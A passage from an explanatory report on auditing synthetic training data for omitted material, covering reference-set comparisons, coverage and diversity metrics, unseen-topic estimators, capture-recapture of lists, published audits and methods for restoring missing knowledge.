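The model itself needs testing because it may have learned the missing material elsewhere, for example in pretraining. A direct question about undercooked kidney beans tests whether the model knows the danger, and a request for a chilli recipe tests whether it mentions the danger unprompted. If none of 50 recipes includes the warning, the model's true rate of including it could still be as high as about 6%.

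### A worked audit of questions for a university chatbot

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, carried out most of these steps for a student chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. The questions were for testing the chatbot, but an audit of training data would work the same way.

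The reference set contains 322 different questions from 89 students, who were asked what they had recently needed to know about their studies. Two people who studied at the faculty sorted these questions into 18 categories, which they fixed before labelling any synthetic questions. The synthetic questions covered only 17 of the categories, so a list based on them would have omitted one. The table shows four of the categories, with expected numbers calculated from the students' questions.

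| Category | Share of real questions | Expected among 1,851 | Found among 1,851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 500 | about 154 |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 139 | 0 |
| Internships | 2.2% | 41 | about 180 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 22 | about 117 |

A category expected to contain 139 questions would not be empty by chance. The 7.5% share is uncertain because it comes from about 24 questions, but even a true share of 5% would mean more than 90 expected questions. Generating more questions would probably not have filled the gap. Random samples of 165 synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and further questions mostly drew on new pages within the same categories.

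Nobody had trained a model on the questions, so the closest substitute for the final step was running the chatbot's search component on both sets. The version that did best on the synthetic questions put the right page among its top five results for 89.6% of them, but for only 52.7% of the real questions that could be scored. The empty category does not account for all of this drop, because accuracy also fell in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared. Real questions were also shorter, averaging 6.8 words compared with 15.7 for synthetic ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in another search system, where tests on synthetic queries implied that over 90% of queries needed help from a language model, compared with 27.8% in tests on real queries.

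The audit also found that the synthetic set had no questions that a good chatbot should decline or refer to someone else, because the generator had written each question from a page that answered it. Of the 322 real questions, 157 had no answer on any fixed page, often because they needed live or personal information.

A reference set of real requests can also miss topics. If 0.3% of students' questions concern some topic, there is a 38% chance that none of 322 questions mentions it. People also don't ask about things they haven't thought of. Someone choosing a care home for their father may ask only about cost, so a list of real requests would include care homes but not the father's wishes. Finding that gap requires a separate list of what a good answer should include.

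### Recall, coverage and diversity scores

Sorting items into categories is slow, so researchers often use embeddings and measure distances between texts instead. Two such measures come from work on image generators. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be real examples and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ generated ones, and let $B_k$ be a ball around an example that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour of the same kind. Then

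$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B_k(y_j)\Big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{some } y_j \in B_k(x_i)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of real examples that lie close to generated ones, with the generated examples setting what counts as close. In coverage, the real examples set it. (This is the general definition of coverage with a sample of real texts as the reference set.)

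A few strange outputs can make recall too high. A generated text unlike all the others has distant neighbours, so its ball is huge and may take in many real texts that it doesn't resemble. Coverage avoids this problem, but it is an average. If 20 of 10,000 real recipes have the bean warning and the synthetic recipes match all the others, coverage is 99.8%. It may even be 100%, because a chilli recipe with the warning and one without it have nearly the same embedding. These measures are more useful when the auditor reads the real examples that have no generated neighbour, since those show what is missing.

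Other scores measure how varied a dataset is without comparing it to anything. The Vendi score starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of $n$ items, on a scale from 0 to 1. After dividing the table by $n$ and finding its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, one calculates

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 if all $n$ texts are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common.

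A score like this can show that a dataset is repetitive, but it cannot show which topics are missing because it doesn't compare the dataset with a reference set. If a dataset covers 100 unrelated topics equally and the developer replaces every document on kidney beans with one on tuning a lute, the score stays at 100. The score also barely changes when a rare topic is removed, falling by less than 0.02% for a topic that makes up 1 in 100,000 documents.

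Simpler diversity scores don't reliably separate human text from model-written text. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) compares the variety of words in samples from several training sets. Alpaca, which a model wrote, scored 64.08, between two collections of conversations with real users, LMSYS-Chat-1M (59.94) and WildChat (86.58).

### Errors on rare words in human text

An auditor can also look for losses in the trained model, using human text that it has never encountered. Let $W$ be the places in that text where a rare word occurs. The average loss is

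$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\big[\ln P_{\text{fresh}}(w) - \ln P_{\text{model}}(w)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{model}}(w)$ is the probability the model gives to the word in its context, and $P_{\text{fresh}}(w)$ is the probability from a comparison model trained only on fresh data. Le used this measure to compare restarted and inheriting lineages. The restarted models gave rare words 62% of the comparison model's probability ($\Delta$ = 0.48), but gave the 1,000 most frequent words 81% ($\Delta$ = 0.21).

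The auditor doesn't have to write a list for this test, because the human text serves as one, and sorting the rare words by loss shows where to look. But the test needs a comparison model and access to word probabilities, which companies often don't provide. It also works only for gaps that involve rare words. A model could predict "kidney" well without knowing that kidney beans can be poisonous, and "What does your father want?" contains no rare words.

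### Estimating what a generator has not yet written

Even without a reference set, it is possible to estimate how much a generator has left unwritten so far. The best-known method grew out of codebreaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If $f_1$ topics appear exactly once among $n$ samples, the probability that the next sample is on a new topic is about

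$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because a randomly chosen sample has a topic found in none of the others only when that topic appears once, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ samples. If 100,000 documents contain 2,000 topics that appear only once, the next document has about a 2% chance of being on a topic not yet in the dataset.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a limit on the error of this estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

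$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true value. For 100,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. The limit holds for any distribution, and the error is usually smaller.

Good–Turing estimates the probability of a new topic, not how many topics are missing. For that, auditors can use Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It also needs $f_2$, the number of topics that appear exactly twice:

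$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If 1,000 topics appear twice, the estimate is about 2,000 unseen topics. Together they would account for the missing 2%, so on average each would come up about once in 100,000 documents. The estimate tends to be too low, because the same 2% could be made up of many more topics that are even rarer.

Both methods can fail badly if the samples are not independent. In a dataset with 100 documents on each of 1,000 randomly drawn topics, every topic appears at least 100 times, so $f_1$ is zero. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new topic is then also zero, although another draw could easily produce one. The auditor should count the 1,000 draws as the samples, not the 100,000 documents. Matching errors push the estimate up instead, because counting variants such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras"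 as different topics can create many false single appearances.

A more basic limit is that both methods estimate only what this generator would still write with the same prompts and settings. If it never writes about a topic, no number of samples will show any sign of that topic. For example, in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine language models 3,000 times to name 50 diseases. They checked the answers against an ontology of 11,872 human diseases, merged different names for the same disease, and used a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many each model would name with 100 times as many further answers. The table gives the results for four of the models, with the estimated totals as a share of the ontology.

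| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Estimated total, share of ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 763 | 763 | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 3% |

Qwen's output leaves out over 11,000 diseases in the ontology, but the estimated number of unseen diseases is zero, only because the model kept repeating the same names. Without the ontology, an auditor could have mistaken this repetition for full coverage.

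Li and colleagues describe the totals as a model's knowledge, which overstates what the totals show. A model might answer a question about a disease that it would never list. In their tests with theorems, clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed and the estimated totals, so the totals partly depend on the prompt. They also checked the method only by predicting up to three times as many answers as they had observed, where it was accurate, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many.

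Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao1 to estimate how many helpful instructions a search for better prompts had not yet found. Their instructions came from the web, a language model's suggestions and prompts that GEPA had improved. They state that the estimate includes instructions their sampling has not yet drawn, but not those that no sampling process could find. *Forking* (2026) used Good–Turing to predict how often a phrase would continue in a way that was absent from the training text. The predictions followed the trend closely but were too low.

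A topic that appears once also counts as seen, although a student model may need several examples to learn it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore add up the probability of everything seen fewer than $\tau$ times:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x) < \tau]$$

where $N_n(x)$ is the number of times $x$ appears in $n$ samples. With a threshold of five, they report about 95% for movement data from wearable sensors and about the same for hospital admissions. These figures are less alarming than they sound. There were only 275 admissions, divided by detailed diagnosis codes, so few codes could have had five patients. They also used observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives anything that never appeared a probability of zero. The idea of a threshold is still useful for auditing training data, but they did not test it on a language model.

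### Choosing a reference list

A language model can write a reference list in seconds, but the list may have the same gaps as the data. If a model leaves kidney beans out of both its recipes and its list of food hazards, the audit will miss the omission. A related model may well leave them out too, so the source of the list matters as much as its length.

Experts are more independent of the model, but a single expert list can be very incomplete. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares 74 published frameworks of risks from AI. It sorts the risks into 24 kinds. The average framework covered eight of these, with a range from one to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems. A developer who audited alignment data against a typical framework would not check for two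 thirds of the kinds of risk. Slattery and colleagues refined their 24 kinds using the same literature, so a risk that no framework mentions could be missing from their list too.

Laws and policies record what governments and companies already worry about. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists risks from both. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test based on that list, reports that the rules of the European Union, the United States and China shared only seven categories at the time. The American executive order then in force mentioned the displacement of workers, but none of the company policies did, so an auditor who relied on those policies alone would not have looked for it.

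A legal document may also mention a risk without covering it well. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that, for every kind of risk, at most half of the federal documents that mentioned it covered it well. For competition between AI developers, the share was below 20%.

Archives such as encyclopedias, library catalogues and medical ontologies are broad, and people compiled many of them before language models existed. They are weaker on recent events and on practical matters such as cooking, for which the SYNTH team used Wikibooks.

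Incident records can fill some of these gaps. A poison centre's call log would have an entry for kidney beans if people had fallen ill from them, even if no cook had thought to ask about the danger. Complaints to a care-home regulator might describe residents whose families moved them against their wishes. These records don't depend on what a model finds relevant, but they contain only harms that have happened and somebody reported.

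A model from another company is the easiest second source to get, and it may list things that the first model omits. But models from different companies often share mistakes and even metaphors, so its independence is doubtful. Combining lists from different sources is safer, and recording where each entry came from lets the auditor check how much the lists overlap.

### Using overlap to estimate what two lists miss

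The overlap between two lists can show roughly how much is missing from both. Suppose a group of social workers lists 60 considerations that matter when someone moves into a care home, and another group compiles 40 from complaints to a regulator. The lists have 24 entries in common, so the social workers found 60% of what is on the complaints list. If they also found 60% of everything that matters, the total is 60/0.6, or 100. Chapman's version of this calculation, which corrects for small numbers, is

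$$\hat{N} = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{c+1} - 1$$

for lists of $a$ and $b$ entries that have $c$ in common. It gives about 99. The combined list has 76 entries, so it probably lacks about 23.

Ecologists developed this method, known as capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers have borrowed it to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors examine the same program, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the assumptions of the classic version: the population stays the same, every member is equally likely to appear on a list, the lists are independent, and entries are matched correctly.

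Related models break the assumption of independence. Suppose two of them list 60 and 40 considerations, as before, but share 36. The estimate falls to about 67 and the combined list has 64, so only three seem to be missing. If the true total is 99, then 35 are actually missing.

Independent lists can mislead just as badly if some entries are much more obvious than others. Say there are 50 obvious considerations, which each list includes with a probability of 0.9, and 50 obscure ones, which each includes with a probability of 0.1. On average, each list has 50 entries and they share 41, so the estimated total is about 61. The combined list has 59, so only about two considerations seem to be missing when 41 actually are. A consideration that neither source would ever list has no effect on the estimate.

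The estimate is too high when the lists share fewer entries than they should. A nurse and a lawyer may share few because each keeps to their own field. Bad matching also reduces the overlap. In ecology, errors in reading genetic samples similarly create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Suppose one list is complete, with 100 entries, and the other has 50, ten of which are invented or worded too differently to match. The simple estimate is then 100 × 50/40, or 125, although nothing is missing from the first list.

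If the lists have similar origins, an auditor should therefore check the matches by hand before treating the estimate as a minimum. A large estimated gap is a good reason to look for a third source, but a small one is weak evidence that the lists are complete.

### Published audits

Few audits of this kind exist. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) concludes that researchers have concentrated on generating data and given relatively little attention to auditing it. In one of the more direct measurements, the AFCS team counted how many facts from Wikipedia articles remain after the articles are rewritten. Most other published audits cover only part of the procedure.

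*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) is the audit closest to a search for missing considerations. It drew up a list of seven groups of values from journals of philosophy, ethics and the study of technology, then used 6,501 hand-labelled examples to train a classifier that labelled three whole datasets. Justice and the rights of people and animals was the least common group in all three. It made up 1.76% of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of human ratings), 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4 (whose answers a model wrote) and 0.04% of WebGPT (OpenAI's set of answers to factual questions). The last two shares correspond to about 88 and eight texts.

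These numbers are rough. The classifier gave each text a single label, so an answer that mentioned someone's rights while mainly giving information would probably count as information. It processed at most 128 tokens of each text, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time, so a share of 0.04% is hard to interpret. In the hand-labelled HH-RLHF sample, the share for justice and rights was 3.12%, well above the classifier's figure for the whole dataset. Obi and colleagues also had no expected frequency to compare with, and a set of factual questions may not need many answers about justice. Still, the audit suggests that a student trained only on the Alpaca data would have few examples in which rights were the main concern.

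The clearest gaps in safety data are in African languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked 20 datasets for coverage of six kinds of harm in Hausa, Swahili and French. They examined each language within a dataset separately, because a total such as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" can hide a language with only a few hundred machine-translated prompts. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

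The audit connects such gaps to other researchers' finding that attacks spread over several turns in languages with little data still drew harmful responses from commercial models roughly 42% to 71% of the time. The link is plausible, but the audit did not test it by training models with and without the missing data.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, show how much a result can depend on the reference. They compared a million synthetic Korean personas from Nvidia with official statistics on sex, age group and province. Their measure was the total variation distance,

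$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q(c) - p(c)|$$

where $q(c)$ is the share of personas in group $c$ and $p(c)$ is the official share. It is the largest error in the share of any combination of groups. Compared with the population register for April 2026, the distance was 1.81 percentage points. Compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, it was 0.56 points. The personas were the same in both comparisons. The two references differ in date and in whether they count Koreans living abroad.

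None of the 204 groups was empty, so the dataset has no gap in coverage on these three attributes. Song and Hong caution that this coverage doesn't show the personas would answer questions as real people do. Every group could be the right size while all the personas in it express the same opinion.

Many quality checks don't look for omissions. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician checked 60 items from an earlier version of a medical training set for factual errors, unsafe recommendations, ambiguous questions and hallucinations. Six items had factual errors and four had unsafe recommendations, but the audit had no category for answers that left out a necessary warning.

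Outsiders can audit only the data that developers release. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI has published none of the human preference data behind its GPT series. For closed models, outsiders must test the finished model instead, for example with stress tests of its specification or the kind of skill diagnosis Luo and colleagues used. These tests can reveal a weakness, but without the data, outsiders can't tell whether the relevant material was missing from the training set, removed by a filter, or present but never learned.

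## How missing material can be put back

Once an audit has found a gap, the developer needs a source for the missing material. If the fact that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous is missing from every model in a lineage and from the data the developer kept, rewording or filtering the models' output cannot supply it. Le points out that the remedies known to work against model collapse all bring in information from outside the loop, such as fresh human text, old data the developer kept, or a check on whether answers are correct.

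This principle applies to fewer gaps than one might think. A model may know about the beans but rarely mention them, and a prompt that asks about food hazards may be enough to bring them up. A model can also work some things out, such as the answer to a sum that nobody has written down, but it can't work out who won an award last month by reasoning alone.

### Writing new questions about weak skills

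Some methods seem to need no outside information, because the model writes its own training material. KITE, from Luo and colleagues, is one of these. It starts with the DINA diagnosis, which infers the model's weak skills from the questions it fails, and asks the model to write new questions that need those skills. To get less predictable questions, KITE changes the probability $q(v)$ of each next token $v$ to

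$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\,r(v)^{\alpha}$$

where $r(v)$ is the token's rank, starting at 1 for the most likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The hundredth most likely token becomes about 32 times as likely relative to the top one as it was before.

The model writes 2,000 questions in each round and answers each of them ten times. KITE scores how much the ten answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, and picks 500 questions from the middle 60% of scores. If the answers all agree, the question is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If they differ widely, the question may be too hard for the model. GPT-5-mini then checks the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the human-written questions plus all the synthetic ones so far.

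The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Human-written questions only | With ordinary self-written questions | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.70% | 48.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.90% | 45.23% |
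| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.56% | 59.19% |

KITE added about two percentage points to the original models' scores, but the human-written questions alone gave roughly half that gain. The improvement was clearest in school mathematics, while on graduate-level science it was no larger than the variation between runs. The step that aimed at weak skills mattered most. Without it, Llama-3-8B averaged 43.2%, slightly less than before training. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores kept rising for nine rounds, by less each time.

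KITE uses outside information both to find failures, by comparing the model's answers with known answers to human-written questions, and to check the new questions, which a stronger model does. Luo and colleagues note that the competing methods had the same checker and gained less. This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters, but it doesn't show that KITE would work without the checker. They also didn't repeat the diagnosis afterwards, so it is unclear whether the weak skills were the ones that improved.

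The method is also poorly suited to a complete blind spot. If a model leaves the bean warning out of all ten versions of a recipe, its answers agree and KITE is likely to discard the request. The score also measures the differences between a question's answers relative to the median difference for that question, so ten paraphrases of one answer can look as uncertain as ten different answers.

### Several models in one lineage

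Another idea is to let several models learn from one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models, using OPT-125m and GPT-2 in separate experiments. They divided the same Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group and fine-tuned each on its share. The models then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled these, divided them among the models again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

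A single model predicted human text best at the start, when it was trained on all the real data rather than a share of it, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, groups of four did best in both model families. The best group size rose with the number of rounds, and with a larger model of 350 million parameters it reached 16, the largest size tested. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but larger groups still did better over many rounds.

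Hodel and West think there are two reasons for this. Text that teaches nothing to the model that wrote it may still be new to another model. Each member of a larger group also trains on less text, which limits the damage once the text is poor. Further tests suggested that training on less text was not the whole explanation. Adding more models trained on the same data did not prevent collapse, but pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two copies of either.

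These models are tiny by current standards, and the study measured average prediction error, which is weak evidence about rare facts. The study also used human text in every round, because the models continued real passages and the researchers used real text to choose which version of each model to keep. The result is therefore better evidence for using different models than for using any particular number of them.

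In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different sets of questions, two in science and one in school mathematics, and then repeatedly trained all three on mixtures that included one another's output. When half of the data came from this shared pool, the models got better at tasks that had been missing from their own data. They also became more alike, with all three performing about equally well on each task.

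Their theory, which uses regression, describes when this kind of sharing can work. Each model's own data may leave part of the true rule undetermined. If all the real data together determine the whole rule, and each round still includes some real data, every model's estimate can end up right on average. But if some part of the rule is in nobody's data, exchanging synthetic examples cannot reveal it.

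### When teachers fill each other's gaps

A developer can also choose teacher models that differ from one another. *X-Token* (2026), on distilling several teachers into one student, reports that teachers with different strengths, such as mathematics and general knowledge, consistently worked better together than more similar ones. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on text from one model or from several, and found signs that the output narrowed less when the text came from several.

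In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) trained four teacher models to differ from one another. The first trained on a full set of mathematics problems. Each later one started from the same original model and trained only on problems that no earlier teacher solved more than half the time. With eight attempts each, the four teachers together solved 59.3% of competition problems, compared with 52.7% for four teachers trained on random quarters of the set. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its first teacher trained on the full set.

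Combining these abilities in one student was harder. Suppose one teacher gives the right next step a probability of 0.9 and three others give it 0.1. Their average is 0.3, so a student that imitates the average will probably take a different step. Lu and colleagues added a training signal for the steps to which the best teacher on each problem gave a higher probability than the others did. The student averaged 16.70% on seven competitions, compared with 15.81% for equal weighting without that signal and 16.37% for the best single teacher. The gain over the best teacher is small, and the student did not learn to solve most of the problems that the four teachers could solve between them.

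Using teacher models from different companies may not fill a gap if the teachers share training data. In a survey of published training data, Vu and colleagues found that the GPT, Llama and PaLM models all drew on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books. If a subject is missing from those sources, teachers from all three companies may lack it.

Shared preferences may also go back to pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors unrelated to the subjects they later tested. The model still favoured particular comparisons for most of those subjects, such as a river for time. None of these comparisons appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so they probably came from pretraining. Two companies that fine-tune on different data could therefore still produce teacher models with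 many of the same habits.

### Checks against the world

A check is most independent when something other than a language model decides the result. A program can run code, a calculation can confirm a sum, and an experiment can settle a question that no document answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*'s arithmetic experiment, a perfect check on synthetic examples nearly doubled the accuracy of the model trained on them. But this kind of check only selects from what the model has already written, so it corrects errors better than it fills gaps.

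Source documents can supply new material as well as check answers. When a model writes questions only from what it has already learned, the questions add no new material, and its mistakes can build up over repeated rounds. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one model play two roles. As the Challenger, it read a passage from one of 20,000 documents and wrote a question whose answer was in the passage. As the Reasoner, it answered the question without seeing the passage.

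The reward for a valid question depends on the share $p$ of the Reasoner's attempts that are right:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

It is 1 when half of the attempts succeed, about 0.28 when 90% do, and 0.04 when all or none do. The questions therefore get harder as the Reasoner improves.

With SPICE, Qwen3-4B's average across mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 43.0% to 48.7%. Two lower-scoring models from another family gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. All four models did better with SPICE than with R-Zero, in which a model invents questions without documents, or Absolute Zero, which limits the questions to code and runs the answers as programs.

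When a gap is complete, the Reasoner never gives the right answer, and the Challenger earns almost nothing for the question. The Reasoner doesn't learn from it either, because training compares each of its eight attempts with their average, and eight failures all score the same. Multiple-choice questions can help, since random guessing among four options gets at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time. The tests mostly measured reasoning, so they don't show how many facts the model picked up from the documents. To teach it a fact about kidney beans, a developer would do better to train it on the text directly, or to use forward KL with a teacher that knows the fact.

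### Collecting material from people

Adding fresh human text is the most general way to put missing material back. Le used invented people, each with a home city, to measure how much it can restore. The table gives the share of people whose city OPT-125m named correctly in later rounds, when no one's home city changed.

| Fresh text in each round | Restarted models | Inheriting models |
|---|---|---|
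| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

The amount of fresh text needed also depends on how fast the subject matter changes. To keep 80% of the rare words that an entirely fresh dataset would have had, Le's trigram lineages needed about 30% fresh text when the source text stayed the same, and about 45% when the source text was new in every round.

Collecting more text at random is an inefficient way to fill a known gap. If 1 in 100,000 documents mentions poisoning from kidney beans, a developer needs a million documents to get ten mentions on average, while staff at a poison centre could write ten in an afternoon. Suppose each round of copying keeps 80% of what the previous model had and no facts change. Under Le's chain equation, if the chance that fresh data supply a particular fact rises from 0.1% to 50%, the long-run chance that the model has that fact rises from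 0.5% to 83%.

Targeted collection can also show what is missing, as the students' questions did at the Warsaw university.

One example of the missing material may not be enough, however. Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each subject to a model's training set, then asked the model for metaphors on the same subjects. When the added metaphor was the model's usual one, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it was unfamiliar, such as time as a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

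That experiment used deliberately implausible comparisons, so a true fact that fits what the model already knows might need fewer copies. A habit might need many more examples. If a thousand recipes in the training data leave out the warning, a few that include it are far outnumbered, so it may be better to correct the existing recipes than to add new ones.

### Who supplies the fresh data

All of this depends on people continuing to find things out and write them down. Le uses Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution, to ask what happens if they can consult a model instead. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until so few people learn for themselves that copying loses its advantage.

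In Le's model, being right about a fact is worth 1, and finding it out costs $c$. People who find out are always right, so they end up with $1-c$. People who ask the AI model pay nothing and are right with probability $a$, the model's accuracy. Everyone then writes down what they believe, and the next AI model trains on that text, together with some text written directly by the current one. People move towards whichever option pays better, so if both remain in use, the two must pay the same:

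$$a^* = 1 - c$$

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the effort of checking the facts reduces that by 0.3. Before the AI model exists, everyone checks the facts and gains 0.7. The first model has learned from accurate text and is nearly always right, so people start asking it instead. Less of the new text then comes from people who checked the facts, and later models become less accurate. This continues until the model is right 70% of the time, when people are no better off than they were without it. A better architecture or more data of the same kind would not change this result.

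Some people must still find things out, or accuracy would fall further. If text passes through the models without loss and a share $u$ of facts changes between one model and the next, the share of training text that must come from people who found out is

$$f^* = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

With 5% of facts changing and a cost of 0.3, the required share is about 12%. If AI models write half of the training text directly, about a quarter of people have to find things out to supply that 12%. If models write more than 88% of the text, the model would not be worth asking even if everyone found things out. Some people also have to find things out when facts never change, if copying loses information. If 90% of facts survive each round of copying, the required share is about 19%.

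Several of these assumptions are strong: everyone has the same costs, facts are independent, people respond to the model's actual accuracy, and developers train on whatever people write without selecting or paying for better text. Le relaxed two of them. When costs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and models wrote 30% of the text, accuracy settled at 81%. The average payoff was 0.84 instead of 0.70, because people with high costs gained from asking the model while others kept finding facts out themselves. When the model repeated whatever most of its training text stated about a fact, accuracy stayed at 70%, but the required share of fresh text rose from 12% to 32%.

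### Why cheap checking changes the outcome

People can also ask the model, check its answer, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. If a check costs $c_v$, their average payoff is

$$1 - c_v - (1-a)\,c$$

With a checking cost of 0.05 and a model that is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.86, well above the 0.70 that others get. Checking therefore spreads, and because people who check write down correct facts, the next models improve. As they improve, checking becomes less worthwhile, and the population settles into a mixture of people who check and people who simply ask. Accuracy is then

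$$a^{**} = 1 - \frac{c_v}{1-c}$$

or about 93% in this example. The result is stable, since any fall in accuracy makes checking more attractive again. It requires a checking cost below $c(1-c)$, here 0.21. If checking costs more than that, it pays no better than finding out, and accuracy returns to 70%.

In a mixture like this, if 5% of facts change each time, about 68% of the training text has to come from people who checked. If models write half of the text, accuracy is only about 90% even if everyone checks. Le concludes that AI systems should make it easy to verify an answer against a source.

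Le confirmed the formulas with simulations that use the same assumptions, but did not test this part of the theory on trained language models or real users. People may not notice how often a model is wrong, and many may never write down what they learn when they check.

The theory also treats every answer as a claim that is either right or wrong. Someone who gets a chilli recipe without the bean warning may check every line against a cookbook that also leaves out the warning, and find no errors.
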